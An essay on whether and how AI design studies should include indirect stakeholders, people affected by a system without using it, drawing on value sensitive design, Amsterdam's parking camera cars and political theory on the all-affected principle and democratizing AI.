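# Including indirect stakeholders in AI design studies

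## Users, affected non-users and the studies that ask about values

An indirect stakeholder of an AI system is someone who does not use the system but is affected by it. Amsterdam's camera cars, for example, have few users but affect nearly everyone who parks, drives or walks in the city. Researchers and developers who want to know what values a system should serve mostly ask its users.

The cars enforce paid parking. As they drive past, software reads the licence plates of vehicles at the kerb and checks each one against a national parking register. A driver who has neither paid nor got a permit has five minutes after the scan to pay. After that, a parking inspector employed by the company that runs the system for the city checks four photographs to see whether the software read the plate correctly and whether the driver had an excuse, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. In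 doubtful cases, the inspector sends a colleague by motor scooter. Otherwise, the municipal tax authorities look up the owner and send a fine. The owner has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs with any bystanders obscured.

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) explored how citizens might dispute what a camera car does. They made a film of just under two minutes about an imaginary car that looks for litter instead of unpaid parking, based on a pilot project in the city. In the film, people feel spied on and avoid the street, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and a model trained on old data sends the collection trucks to the wrong places. Citizens then get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and receive a decision. In response, the city puts a notice of purpose on the car, makes it discard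 personal data before sending anything on, has a person check the images, and updates the model regularly.

Seven experts from the researchers' university assessed a rough cut of the film. The researchers then showed the finished version to 17 civil servants who work with AI for Amsterdam, ten of them in innovation and R&D, and interviewed each one, typically for 30 to 45 minutes. They interviewed no citizens, which they name as a limitation, and they suggest that later work include citizens, civil society and businesses.

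The researchers wanted to know what obstacles a city would meet in opening its AI to dispute, and civil servants were sensible people to ask. They also knew things that a single resident would be unlikely to see, such as that affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than poorer ones and get better service as a result. But much of what they said was about citizens, and so was second-hand. The interviewees said that citizens and civic groups wrongly believed the parking cars recorded images of people in the street. Yet the appeals website has to obscure bystanders, so the cameras evidently do photograph some of them. Only those bystanders could have told the researchers whether they minded the photograph itself, its storage or the lack of any notice.

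*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, gives the usual definitions of the two roles. Direct stakeholders are the people or organisations who interact with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. Because the definition includes output, the inspector who only ever sees four photographs is a direct stakeholder, or user, as is a caseworker who reads a risk score on a screen. The pedestrian in the background of the photograph is an indirect stakeholder. With a chatbot, the person typing is the user, and a neighbour or former partner they discuss is an indirect stakeholder. Some cases are hard to classify, such as the motorist who opens the appeals website.

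### What a study of values tries to find out

A design study gathers people's needs, values or judgments to shape a system or assess an existing one. "Value" here means whatever people find important in life, with most weight given to moral and ethical concerns, as in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017). To assess an AI system's values, researchers find out which values people name in connection with it, how they rank them and which trade-offs they accept, then compare the answers with what the system does.

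Asking people directly what privacy means to them tends to work poorly, because they hold views they cannot readily put into words. Interviewers therefore describe a case, ask whether it is all right, and then ask why. The 2006 chapter by Friedman and colleagues gives the example of an older person considering video monitoring at home, who does not mind relatives knowing that visitors come but does not want them to know who the visitors are. Asked "why?" again, the person explains that there might be a new friend, and that this is none of the family's business. Researchers can also vary the scale of a practice to find where people become uncomfortable, for instance by asking how they would feel if anyone could search public records by state, city, home address or a person's full name. To study trade-offs, the interviewer may describe two ways of settling a conflict, with a reason for each,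 and ask which is closer to the respondent's own view.

Conflicts between values are common in AI systems. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, break each value down into criteria that an assessor can check, and show that some criteria exclude one another. They imagine a model that processes life insurance applications using medical data. Explainability requires that applicants can understand the decision, but some methods explain it by comparing the applicant's case with records from the training data, which may expose the medical details of the people in those records. A rejected applicant might accept that risk to get an explanation, but people whose records are in the training data and who have no application pending bear the risk and get nothing in return.

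No calculation can determine how much privacy an explanation is worth, and Yurrita and colleagues argue that developers and auditors should not decide this by themselves. They want to involve experts in the field of application (here, doctors and an insurance specialist) and "decision subjects", the laypeople about whom the system decides. Decision subjects contribute lived experience and have their own reasons for wanting information: to check that a decision was fair, to contest it, and to learn what happens to their data.

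### Value sensitive design

The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders is part of value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, began to develop in the 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces the approach to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer system design. The name first appeared in print in 1996, and workshops in 1999 and 2000 brought in more researchers.

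Designers who follow the approach alternate between three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out who the direct and indirect stakeholders are, how the system will affect each group, which values are at stake, and what a word like "trust" or "consent" should mean in that case. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they study the technology itself to see which values its properties favour or hinder and how they could build it differently.

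One of the early projects, UrbanSim, simulates how a metropolitan region will grow over twenty years or more under different policies. In its conceptual work, the team decided that the simulation should be fair, accountable and helpful to democratic debate, and that it should not favour or rule out in advance anything that residents, businesses or environmental groups might care about. The team drew partly on empirical research into people's environmental values to choose which measures the program would report, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year. Some people care most about walkable neighbourhoods, which affected the technical requirements because simulating journeys on foot takes a finer spatial grid than simulating car traffic.

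Designers are supposed to identify indirect stakeholders at the outset and list the benefits and harms for each group. According to the 2006 chapter, they often ignore these stakeholders. Its example is the computerised medical record, which designers often planned around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues go further and expect designers to justify both the groups they include and those they leave out.

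Designers can partly meet this demand to consider indirect stakeholders without speaking to any. A team can write "pedestrians: privacy" in a table and move on. The 2017 survey does recommend that designers confirm or revise such a list through empirical work, and it accepts advocates for affected people who cannot represent themselves. Critics have found the guidance thin, and Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*. Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the approach leaves it unclear how designers should identify stakeholders and what they should do with empirical findings. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues wanted to begin with fieldwork, so that the values would come from people's practices rather than from a list the researchers had brought with them.

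User-centred design, the more established tradition, starts from the person using the product. A study of rental e-scooters would ask whether riders can find a scooter, unlock it and pay for it. It would leave out pedestrians who have to step around badly parked scooters, though they may meet more scooters in a week than many riders do. Kegalle and colleagues list similar pairs for other everyday services: Airbnb hosts and guests and the neighbours who hear the noise, or drivers using a navigation app and the residents of the quiet street where it sends them. Participatory design goes further by making users co-designers, but in practice it has often been limited to workers and management within organisations.

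A system can be easy to use and still be objectionable. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen imagined a program that looks for fraud by asking applicants for unemployment benefit many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. It might get excellent usability scores, but some people would still find it unacceptable on privacy grounds.

The contrast between the two traditions is easy to exaggerate. The international standard in this area, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025, uses the term "human-centred" design. A 2022 post from NHS Digital, *How a 20 year old standard is still relevant today*, quotes the reason: the standard also addresses effects on stakeholders beyond "those typically considered as users". According to the post, the standard's description of users also includes people whom a product affects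 indirectly. On that reading, the pedestrian is a user of the scooter. This broad definition is meant to be inclusive, but it makes a statement like "we consulted our users" hard to interpret, which is one reason to reserve "user" for people who operate a system or work with its output.

### One person in several roles

"Direct" and "indirect" describe a person's relation to a particular system, and the same person can be both kinds of stakeholder. An urban planner who runs UrbanSim to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder. A planner who also lives in the region is an indirect stakeholder too, because the chosen plan will affect the traffic he or she travels in.

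Someone who applies for public benefits through an online form is a user of the form. If a model then scores the application, the claimant is an indirect stakeholder in the model, because they never use it and may not know it exists. The caseworker who reads the score is a direct stakeholder. But a caseworker who falls ill or loses their job may also claim benefits, and would then be an indirect stakeholder whose score another caseworker reads.

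A study that sorts its participants by occupation will miss that one person can hold different roles, so researchers do better to make clear which role a question is about. The 2017 survey describes a study by Alexei Czeskis and colleagues of phone apps that parents use to monitor their teenagers. Each participant answered from two positions in turn, for example first as a parent who uses the app and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it. Because the same person answers both times, any change in the answers comes from the change of position.

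People who use a system directly do not necessarily have power over it. Workers on an assembly line may use a system all day and have no say over how it works or whether they use it. A study that consults users may therefore still miss the people with the least influence, including the least influential users.

### Consultation, proxies and the representation gap

Consultation means asking people for their views without giving them power over the decision. A civil servant interviewed by Alfrink and colleagues said that Amsterdam's work participation and income department wanted to use AI to evaluate applications for assistance benefits. A work participation council, when consulted, advised against it. The civil servant, who had helped to develop the proposal, felt that the council had not fully grasped the design despite considerable efforts to explain it. The council may have disagreed,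 but the researchers interviewed only city staff.

A proxy is a person, model or data source that researchers use in place of indirect stakeholders' own answers. Examples include a caseworker who reports what claimants want, an advocate, a language model that plays the part of a resident, and a log of users' complaints. Some proxies may be good, but researchers can only tell by comparing the proxy with answers from the people it replaces.

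The representation gap is the difference between the values an assessment reports and those it would report if it counted everyone the system affects. A decision rule from the 2017 survey, "value dams and flows", shows how this gap can change a design. Designers first drop any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favour the remaining options that many people like. Studies have set the threshold for dropping an option at roughly 7 to 10%. In an example with invented numbers, a system affects 100 people, of whom 20 are users, and one user and 40 of the 80 non-users strongly oppose a feature. Designers who study only the users would find 5% opposed, which is below the threshold, and keep the feature. They would drop it if they studied all 100 people, because 41% are opposed.

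If only 4 of the 80 non-users had objected, both studies would have found an objection rate of 5%. An assessment that leaves people out may therefore still be correct, but the designers cannot tell whether it is.

Leaving indirect stakeholders out of a study may cause three problems. Designers may miss facts, harms or concerns because nobody asked the people who knew about them. They may also settle a trade-off by the preferences of those who gain from it, without hearing from those who lose by it. Finally, denying people a say in a system that affects them may be wrong in itself, even when the resulting design is good.

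## Who counts as an indirect stakeholder

Designers can tell whether they have left someone out only if they know who belonged on the list. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, put value sensitive design's definition of a stakeholder into logical form and add a premise about what follows from being one. With P for a person and T for a technical system, the two premises are:

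- P is a stakeholder ⇔ P interacts with T, or T affects P.
- Designers should value P's perspective ⇔ P is a stakeholder.

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the second premise claims both that designers should value the perspective of everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, and that they have no such duty to anyone else. Ajmani and colleagues argue that this definition includes some people it shouldn't and also leaves out some people it should include.

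The researchers argue by thought experiment. They describe a case, change one thing in it and follow the premises to a conclusion. If the conclusion is absurd, something is wrong with the premises. This method can show what follows from accepting a definition, but not what any real group of people thinks, and the researchers warn against using it in place of interviews.

### The prison owner and the alien legislator

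In their example, T predicts how likely a convicted defendant is to reoffend, and judges use the prediction in sentencing. T resembles real systems such as COMPAS, a risk tool used in Wisconsin courts. T stays the same throughout the example, and only P changes. If P is a judge, P interacts with T, so P is a stakeholder and designers should value P's perspective, which few people would dispute.

The owner of a for-profit prison never uses the system, but if it overestimates the risk of reoffending, judges may send more people to prison and the owner will earn more. Because the system affects the owner, the definition makes the owner a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value. Ajmani and colleagues find this unacceptable because the pursuit of profit has done serious harm in prison systems. They conclude that the definition, which doesn't distinguish purely financial interests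 from others, includes too many people.

How absurd this is depends on what "value" means. The conclusion is hard to accept if valuing the owner's perspective means counting a wish for more prisoners as a reason to build a harsher predictor. But designers can also value a perspective in the weaker sense of learning what it is and taking note of it. A prison owner may know facts relevant to the design, such as whether a contract with the state guarantees a minimum number of occupied beds. Leaving the owner off the list also hides who stands to gain from the system's errors. On this reading, designers can use the definition to identify whose perspectives to consider, but they need a separate rule for how much weight to give each interest.

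The prison-owner case is much less damaging on the weaker reading, but the definition then also gives everyone else less protection. It gives a defendant no more than it gives the owner, and a design team could satisfy it by interviewing defendants and then ignoring what they said.

The opposite case is a legislator who does not use the predictor and, the researchers suppose, is unlikely to be much affected by it. The definition would exclude legislators, so designers of a system with large consequences for public policy would not need to consult them. One could reply that the predictor does affect legislators because unhappy constituents may vote them out, but this would not apply to a legislator elected for life. One could also reply that any legislator might one day stand trial, but so might anyone else, and this reasoning would make a corrupt legislator a more central stakeholder than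 an honest one.

To get round such replies, Ajmani and colleagues invent a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy for them. It lives several light-years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it does not care what happens here, though it can hear policy questions and give its view. Many people would say that designers should consider the view of a properly elected lawmaker. The definition gives designers no reason to do so, because its only criteria are interaction and effect, not legitimacy.

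This objection relies on the "only if" half of the second premise, the claim that designers need not value anyone outside the definition. Value sensitive design probably doesn't include this claim. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to give reasons for leaving groups out, which is a weaker demand than telling them to disregard everyone the system does not affect. A team building a sentencing tool would in any case have to deal with the legislature, because it makes sentencing law. The alien has authority over the system, and one can accept that authority without calling the alien a stakeholder.

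### Legitimacy and marginalisation as repairs

One solution that Ajmani and colleagues try comes from research on organisations, where the idea of a stakeholder originated. Following Robert Phillips, they count someone as a legitimate stakeholder if and only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to that person, and they tell designers to value the perspectives of legitimate stakeholders only. This definition excludes the prison owner, who is not a client paying for T and to whom T owes nothing beyond what it owes all human beings, such as respect for basic rights. They include the alien because people elected it to make policy.

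Both results are less secure than they look. If the prison company bought the predictor or helped pay for it, the contract would make the company a legitimate stakeholder, even though its interest in full cells would not have changed. The alien's inclusion does not follow from the new definition, which requires the system to have an obligation to the alien. Winning an election instead gives the alien authority over the system. Including the alien would require adding that developers have a duty to heed elected lawmakers.

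The repair has a more serious problem with indirect stakeholders. It excludes the prison owner by setting aside the obligations that a system has to everybody. But a pedestrian photographed by a camera car has no contract or other special relationship with the city, and their claim rests on a right to privacy that everyone has. If such general rights do not make a person a legitimate stakeholder, the pedestrian is excluded along with the prison owner. If they do, nearly everyone qualifies again, and designers must judge case by case whether a system puts someone's rights at risk.

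The other repair keeps the original definition but adds a rule that designers should give priority to stakeholders from systemically marginalised groups. The rule draws on critical race theory, which studies how law and institutions sustain racial inequality and which researchers have applied to human-computer interaction. For example, a person from a racial minority who has a previous conviction is a stakeholder because the predictor affects their sentence. If their view conflicts with the prison owner's, theirs takes priority.

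Under this rule the prison owner remains a stakeholder but other people's interests take priority, which fits the weaker sense of "value". The rule does not resolve the case of the alien. It also assumes that designers can tell which groups are marginalised in a given setting, and that belonging to such a group is a good guide to who needs priority. Those assumptions are reasonable for a risk tool in a country where courts have treated racial groups differently. They help less when the conflict is within a marginalised group, for instance between defendants and victims of crime from the same neighbourhood. Ajmani and colleagues see merit in the rule, which they do not present as self-evident, because designers who adopt it must state their moral position openly, so that others can dispute it.

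### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Legitimacy is one of three attributes in a scheme that the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published in 1997 to explain how managers choose among competing demands. A stakeholder has power if it can make the organisation do something it would not otherwise do, legitimacy if its claim is proper, and urgency if its claim is pressing. Anyone with at least one of these attributes is a stakeholder, and managers pay more attention to those with two or three. Stakeholders with urgency alone rank lowest, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood compare them to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears". Ajmani and colleagues give the example of a researcher who studies recidivism predictors and has a paper due.

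A city might use a model to score applications for benefits. An applicant has a legitimate claim because the city owes applicants a lawful decision, and the claim is urgent if the rent is due, but the applicant has almost no power. The vendor that supplies the model has a legitimate claim through its contract, and it has power because the city depends on it for repairs and updates. Its claim becomes urgent when the contract is up for renewal, and the vendor then has all three attributes. A passer-by in the background of a parking photograph has at most a legitimate claim to privacy. They have no power over the city, and their claim isn't urgent if they never learn that the photograph exists.

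This ranking of vendor, claimant and passer-by is probably about right as a prediction of whom the city will listen to. It would be perverse to use it to decide whom to consult, since the city already listens to the vendor and the passer-by has no other way to be heard. Power matters to a design study mostly as a warning about who will be heard without the study. Urgency is a better guide to whom to ask first than to who counts, because a person can have a great deal at stake in a system without knowing about it.

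### The all-affected principle

Political theorists have similarly debated who should take part in a democratic decision. The all-affected principle says that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all, and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it the best general principle of inclusion anyone was likely to find, but he had doubts almost at once. A Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl wrote about governments, but many later authors also apply the principle to companies and charities. They include forms of influence besides voting, such as a right to speak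 at a hearing or a rule that obliges decision makers to review how their choices affect people.

Some versions of the all-affected principle closely match the definition of a stakeholder. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, formulate it so that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects that person's interests. The "only if" half excludes unaffected people, as some theorists want. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, imagines a decision that affects a thousand people and on which a million unaffected people also vote, so that the thousand no longer govern themselves. The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued that the extra voters would do no harm, because people with no interest at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people also vote out of prejudice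 or a wish to control how others live, as they plausibly would in a vote on how to sentence criminals.

By this standard, the definition is right not to count the alien legislator as having a stake of its own. Its claim to be heard comes from the people who elected it. If the affected people elected it, listening to it is a way of listening to them, though an indifferent legislator may represent them poorly.

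Goodin identified a deeper difficulty with the principle in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can use the principle to fix the group beforehand. Suppose, as Lagerspetz does, that one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only the people the decision actually affects may take part, A should decide if the first option wins and B if the second does. The participants therefore cannot be identified until the decision they are supposed to make has already been made.

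Design teams face the same circular problem. Suppose Amsterdam has to choose whether its parking cars store photographs that show bystanders or immediately erase the bystanders from the images in the car. The first option affects bystanders, but the second may hardly affect them. A team that consulted only people affected by the finished system would have to make this choice before it knew whether to consult bystanders about it.

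The obvious solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. Goodin accepts this and argues that the options are themselves the result of a decision. The money or time that goes into one project could have gone into countless others, so everyone who might have gained from those other uses is possibly affected. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin concludes that in principle almost every person alive ought to have "a vote on virtually everything", wherever the decision is made.

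Goodin accepts that this is impractical and suggests looking for workable arrangements that come close to it. Lagerspetz objects that the principle gives no way to identify those arrangements. If the whole world cannot decide a question, it does not follow that a nation should decide it rather than a town. People had turned to the principle to draw boundaries, but it sets none on Goodin's reading.

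A designer has an easier task than a constitution writer, because a design brief usually limits the options. The team can list the versions it is seriously considering and include the people any of them might affect. A teaching *Glossary* on value sensitive design seems to take a similar approach when it counts those who "might reasonably be affected". But only the word "reasonably" keeps this definition from leading to Goodin's conclusion, and a limited brief can leave out the most important choice. For example, a study of two kinds of camera car has no place for people who would rather the city spent the money on inspectors.

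### Being subject to a decision

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who is subject to an authority, whether or not a particular decision changes their lives. Olympe de Gouges appealed to this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that women, who could be executed, should also be able to enter the legislature. Because a government's jurisdiction exists before any one decision, the group can be known in advance, which avoids Goodin's circle.

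For the recidivism predictor, the principle includes defendants, whom the court can imprison based on a score, but excludes the prison owner and the defendants' children, who may lose a parent for years. For the camera cars, it would include the motorist who gets a fine but exclude the pedestrian in the photograph. This is a serious drawback for AI design, since many indirect stakeholders are people about whom nobody makes a decision.

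Theorists also disagree about whether a person is "subject" when a law binds them or when the state coerces them. Andrić (2020) argues that both readings give the wrong answer in some cases, such as when one country's authorities give administrative assistance to another's. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the all-subjected principle as sympathetically as they can, still find serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. A design team could similarly treat people whom a system scores or sanctions as a group it must always include, while also including others the system affects.

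### Influence in proportion to stakes

Having a stake can also be a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They measure stakes by how much the options affect a person's flourishing, not by money or by how strongly the person feels. People with no stake would get no formal power, but they could still persuade others with good arguments.

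Their proposal includes a formula for weighting votes. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that counts a given gain for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. In a choice between x and y, the weight of each person's vote is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes according to their interests, the option with the greater total weight of votes also has the higher total of f(I) across all voters.

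Suppose a city is choosing between two versions of a model that flags benefit claims for investigation. In this made-up example, the stricter version would save five caseworkers a little time, a gain of 1 each, and harm one claimant, a loss of 9. The stricter version wins five to one if everyone's vote counts equally, but loses nine to five if votes are weighted by how much each person would gain or lose.

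Even if designers could measure stakes this precisely, they would still need to ask people what they prefer. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a stake shows how much a choice matters to someone, but not which option the person prefers. For example, designers may be confident that the choice between a fuller explanation and stricter privacy matters a great deal to insurance applicants, but not know which they would choose.

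Proportional weighting also handles the prison owner better than either repair did. The owner has a stake, but losing some income matters little compared with a defendant's years in prison. Angell and Huseby, who also favour weighting by stakes, point out that the amount of money at stake need not match the strength of the interest. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life may well have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment in it. Defendants who have broken the law still have a claim. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even convicted criminals keep a stake in political decisions and that it is usually wrong to take away their vote.

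The advocates of weighting disagree about what else should affect a person's weight. The function f in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula gives more weight to people who are worse off, so it partly serves the same purpose as the rule about marginalised groups, but it applies to individuals. Angell and Huseby would weight a vote only by how far the decision affects the voter. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total amount of voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. Their scheme would suit indirect stakeholders badly. A claimant whom separate models score for housing, benefits and child welfare would have to divide that voting power among three systems, while someone affected by only one system could use it all there.

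### When a system affects nearly everyone a little

Designers could list, at least roughly, the people a recidivism predictor affects, but they can't do the same for general-purpose AI. A chatbot may affect people who appear in its training data, people its users ask about, workers whose employers adopt it, and readers of the text it produces. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed some of the people with indirect ties to AI and asked whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system is public-facing. Under the definition, nearly everyone is, so it no longer helps a researcher decide whom to interview.

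Weighting by stakes helps only in part, because many small stakes can outweigh a few large ones. For example, a chatbot's developers might be deciding whether it should help users find a private person's home address. A million users would each gain 0.001 from the convenience, or 1,000 in total. A hundred people hiding from a violent former partner would each lose 9, or 900 in total. The users would win the weighted vote. A function f that strongly favoured the badly off could reverse the result, but someone has to choose the function. Angell and Huseby would add a limit, based on people's equal moral worth, that forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others in all but extreme cases.

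It is more useful to ask who has a stake in a particular design choice than who has a stake in the whole system. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, because a person may care greatly about the choice between A and B but hardly care about the one between B and C. Almost everyone has a slight stake in a chatbot, but far fewer people have a large stake in whether it gives out addresses, and researchers can identify many of them.

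Value sensitive design uses a rule of thumb to narrow the field. Its key stakeholders are people "who are or will be significantly implicated by the technology", a phrase Ajmani and colleagues quote from its literature. Some such threshold is unavoidable, and Lagerspetz also limits the all-affected principle to people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. But the word "significantly" leaves researchers a great deal of discretion. One team studying camera cars might look at how often the cars photograph people, and interview residents of the busiest streets. Another might look at the worst harm a single photograph could do, and seek out people who are hiding from someone. Both teams would have followed the rule, because it gives no way to weigh a small chance of grave harm against near-certain mild annoyance. A team that is short of time also has a motive to decide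 that the people who are hardest to reach are not significantly affected.

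## Whether affected people have a claim to be consulted

Once a team has worked out whom a system significantly affects, it still has to decide what it owes them. Researchers in human-computer interaction tend to assume an answer when they call these people "stakeholders". Ajmani and colleagues observe that researchers in the field regard leaving stakeholders out of a design process as evading a moral obligation. But being affected by a system doesn't necessarily entitle people to a say in it, so the obligation needs an argument.

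The most ambitious argument appeals to people's standing, meaning their entitlement to take part in certain decisions whether or not this improves the decisions. It has four premises.

1. The system affects people's important interests.
2. People whose important interests a decision affects have a claim to a say in it.
3. Design choices are decisions of that kind.
4. Consulting people in a design study honours their claim.

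If all four premises are true, a team that never consults affected people wrongs them even when its system works well. The position paper *The Right to AI* (2025) relies on something close to premise 2 when it calls for a right that would let communities influence AI systems. A hypothetical case can test the premises. A city uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and researchers interview twelve claimants about how the model should work.

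Premise 1 is a factual claim that holds in some cases and not in others. An investigation that holds up a payment can cause a claimant to lose their home, while a pedestrian in the background of a parking photograph may lose very little. The model's effect also has to be compared with what would have happened without it. If the office would have investigated the same people anyway, the model has changed little for them, however much the investigation harms them.

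### The woman and her suitors

Premise 2 is a version of the all-affected principle, to which the philosopher Robert Nozick offered a counterexample. Four men propose to a woman. Her decision will deeply affect all four, as well as anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, yet nobody would suggest that she and the four men vote on it. Anna Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that weighting the votes by what each person has at stake does not solve the problem. The woman would have the most votes, but the suitors would still have some, and it is hard to believe that they should have any.

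The usual explanation is that the woman has a right to decide whom she marries, even if her choice makes other people unhappy. Stilz thinks she still has to consider the suitors' interests and avoid hurting them needlessly, for instance in how she breaks the news. This duty concerns how she decides and doesn't give the suitors a part in the decision.

A benefits office cannot use this defence, because it has no private life to protect and holds its powers on behalf of the public, including the claimants. Nozick's example therefore limits premise 2 but does not refute it for public agencies.

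Private developers are a harder case, because Stilz extends the woman's defence to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, which affected their interests, but she holds that Harvard may choose its students without giving applicants a say. If the rejected applicants had been given a vote, they could have outvoted the students and staff and admitted themselves, and the university would have struggled to do its work. Justice still forbids Harvard from rejecting people for their race, religion or sex. Other theorists, such as Carol Gould, want firms, universities and churches to include everyone they affect. By Stilz's reasoning, a company that builds a chatbot would have to respect the privacy of the people its users discuss, but would not have to let them help design the chatbot.

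How well this defence works for a company probably depends on whether people can go elsewhere. A student whom Harvard rejects can apply to other universities. A job applicant has less choice if all the large employers in the area screen candidates with the same software.

Stilz also extends the defence to political communities. She thinks the Navajo Nation alone should decide whether its elementary schools teach in Navajo or English, even though outsiders who sell textbooks or teach English have an interest in the answer. The defence protects a community only against people who do not belong to it, so a city cannot use it against claimants who live there.

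Any argument that affected people are entitled to a say must explain why fair treatment would not be enough. Almost every moral theory requires decision makers to consider the interests they affect, but a benevolent monarch could weigh the subjects' interests, let advocates speak for them and listen to their pleas without giving them any power.

One objection to the monarch is that the subjects depend entirely on goodwill that may not last. Political philosophers call this domination. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) takes its account of domination from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such control in return. A claimant whose payments depend on a model chosen entirely by officials seems to fit this description.

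Wielinga and Buijsman also cite psychological studies in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak and if the decision makers showed they were willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer when its rules were explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have found that no better division was available. People can also feel fairly treated without having received what they are owed, as they might after a well-run sham consultation, so the argument from domination supports premise 2 better.

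### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

Claimants already have some say over the benefits office. They can vote in city elections, appeal against decisions and go to court. Under Premise 3, they also have a claim to a say in the design of the office's software.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. His first objection is that AI does not need democratic approval of its own. Participation needs a justification because it takes time and resources and can lead to worse decisions. Coercive power, a pervasive impact on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify it, but Himmelreich argues that AI itself introduces none of these. A benefits office, for example, could already stop people's payments before it had a model, and any pervasive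 effects come from the institution and the society around it.

His other four objections concern what participation would do:

- It would be redundant, because it overlaps with the ways in which societies already govern institutions.
- It takes resources that marginalised people lack, such as time, money, connections and the freedom to organise, so it produces injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, in that the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
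- It is the wrong remedy. People call for participation because of injustices like discriminatory hiring software, and participation need not cure them.

Himmelreich still wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In the benefits case, that might mean closer public oversight of the whole office instead of a design workshop about its model.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) accept in their reply, *Beyond Participatory AI*, that participation is costly and that not everybody can take part, and they propose involving representative groups. They reject the claim that AI does not coerce people, arguing that medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that people in modern societies cannot opt out. They also argue that a system's effects cannot be blamed on society alone, because developers build values into the system. Whoever defines "fair"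 for a model, for example, helps determine how it will treat particular groups.

The point about coercion gives little support to premise 3. Maas and Moreno Inglés grant that a single application may create no new coercion, and a design study is usually about a single application. In their broad sense of coercion, banks and the electricity grid coerce people too. The point about values supports the premise better. Someone has to set the score above which a claim goes to an investigator, and that person decides which claimants the office will use its powers against, even if those powers are not new.

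Wielinga and Buijsman better answer the objection that consultation is redundant. They cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often introduced algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Voting for the council gives claimants little control over a model the council never discussed. If an elected government had ordered the model, Wielinga and Buijsman would no longer call its use domination, though they think it could still oppress groups whose views the government had ignored. General laws on AI also give affected people little control over particular uses. A law that requires watermarks on AI-generated work, for example, does not settle whether companies may replace their translators with AI.

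Wielinga and Buijsman also dispute two of Himmelreich's other objections. They argue that social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so their impact cannot be attributed to an older institution. They think a process that gave oppressed groups effective representation would probably help against discrimination, although they allow that other remedies might do more.

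Premise 3 therefore looks sound where officials or developers make choices that matter to people and no elected body has considered them. It is weaker where a council has debated the model and can withdraw it. Himmelreich's own proposal could even satisfy it, if public oversight of the office extended to its software. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) has since described eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, while accepting that democratizing AI may have drawbacks.

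### Whether twelve interviews can authorise anything

Maas and Moreno Inglés defend participation but deny that it empowers anyone by itself. As long as developers choose whom to invite and which suggestions to adopt, participants are like the subjects of a kindly dictator. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this to voluntary ethics guidelines, which companies can ignore, and say that participation needs "teeth".

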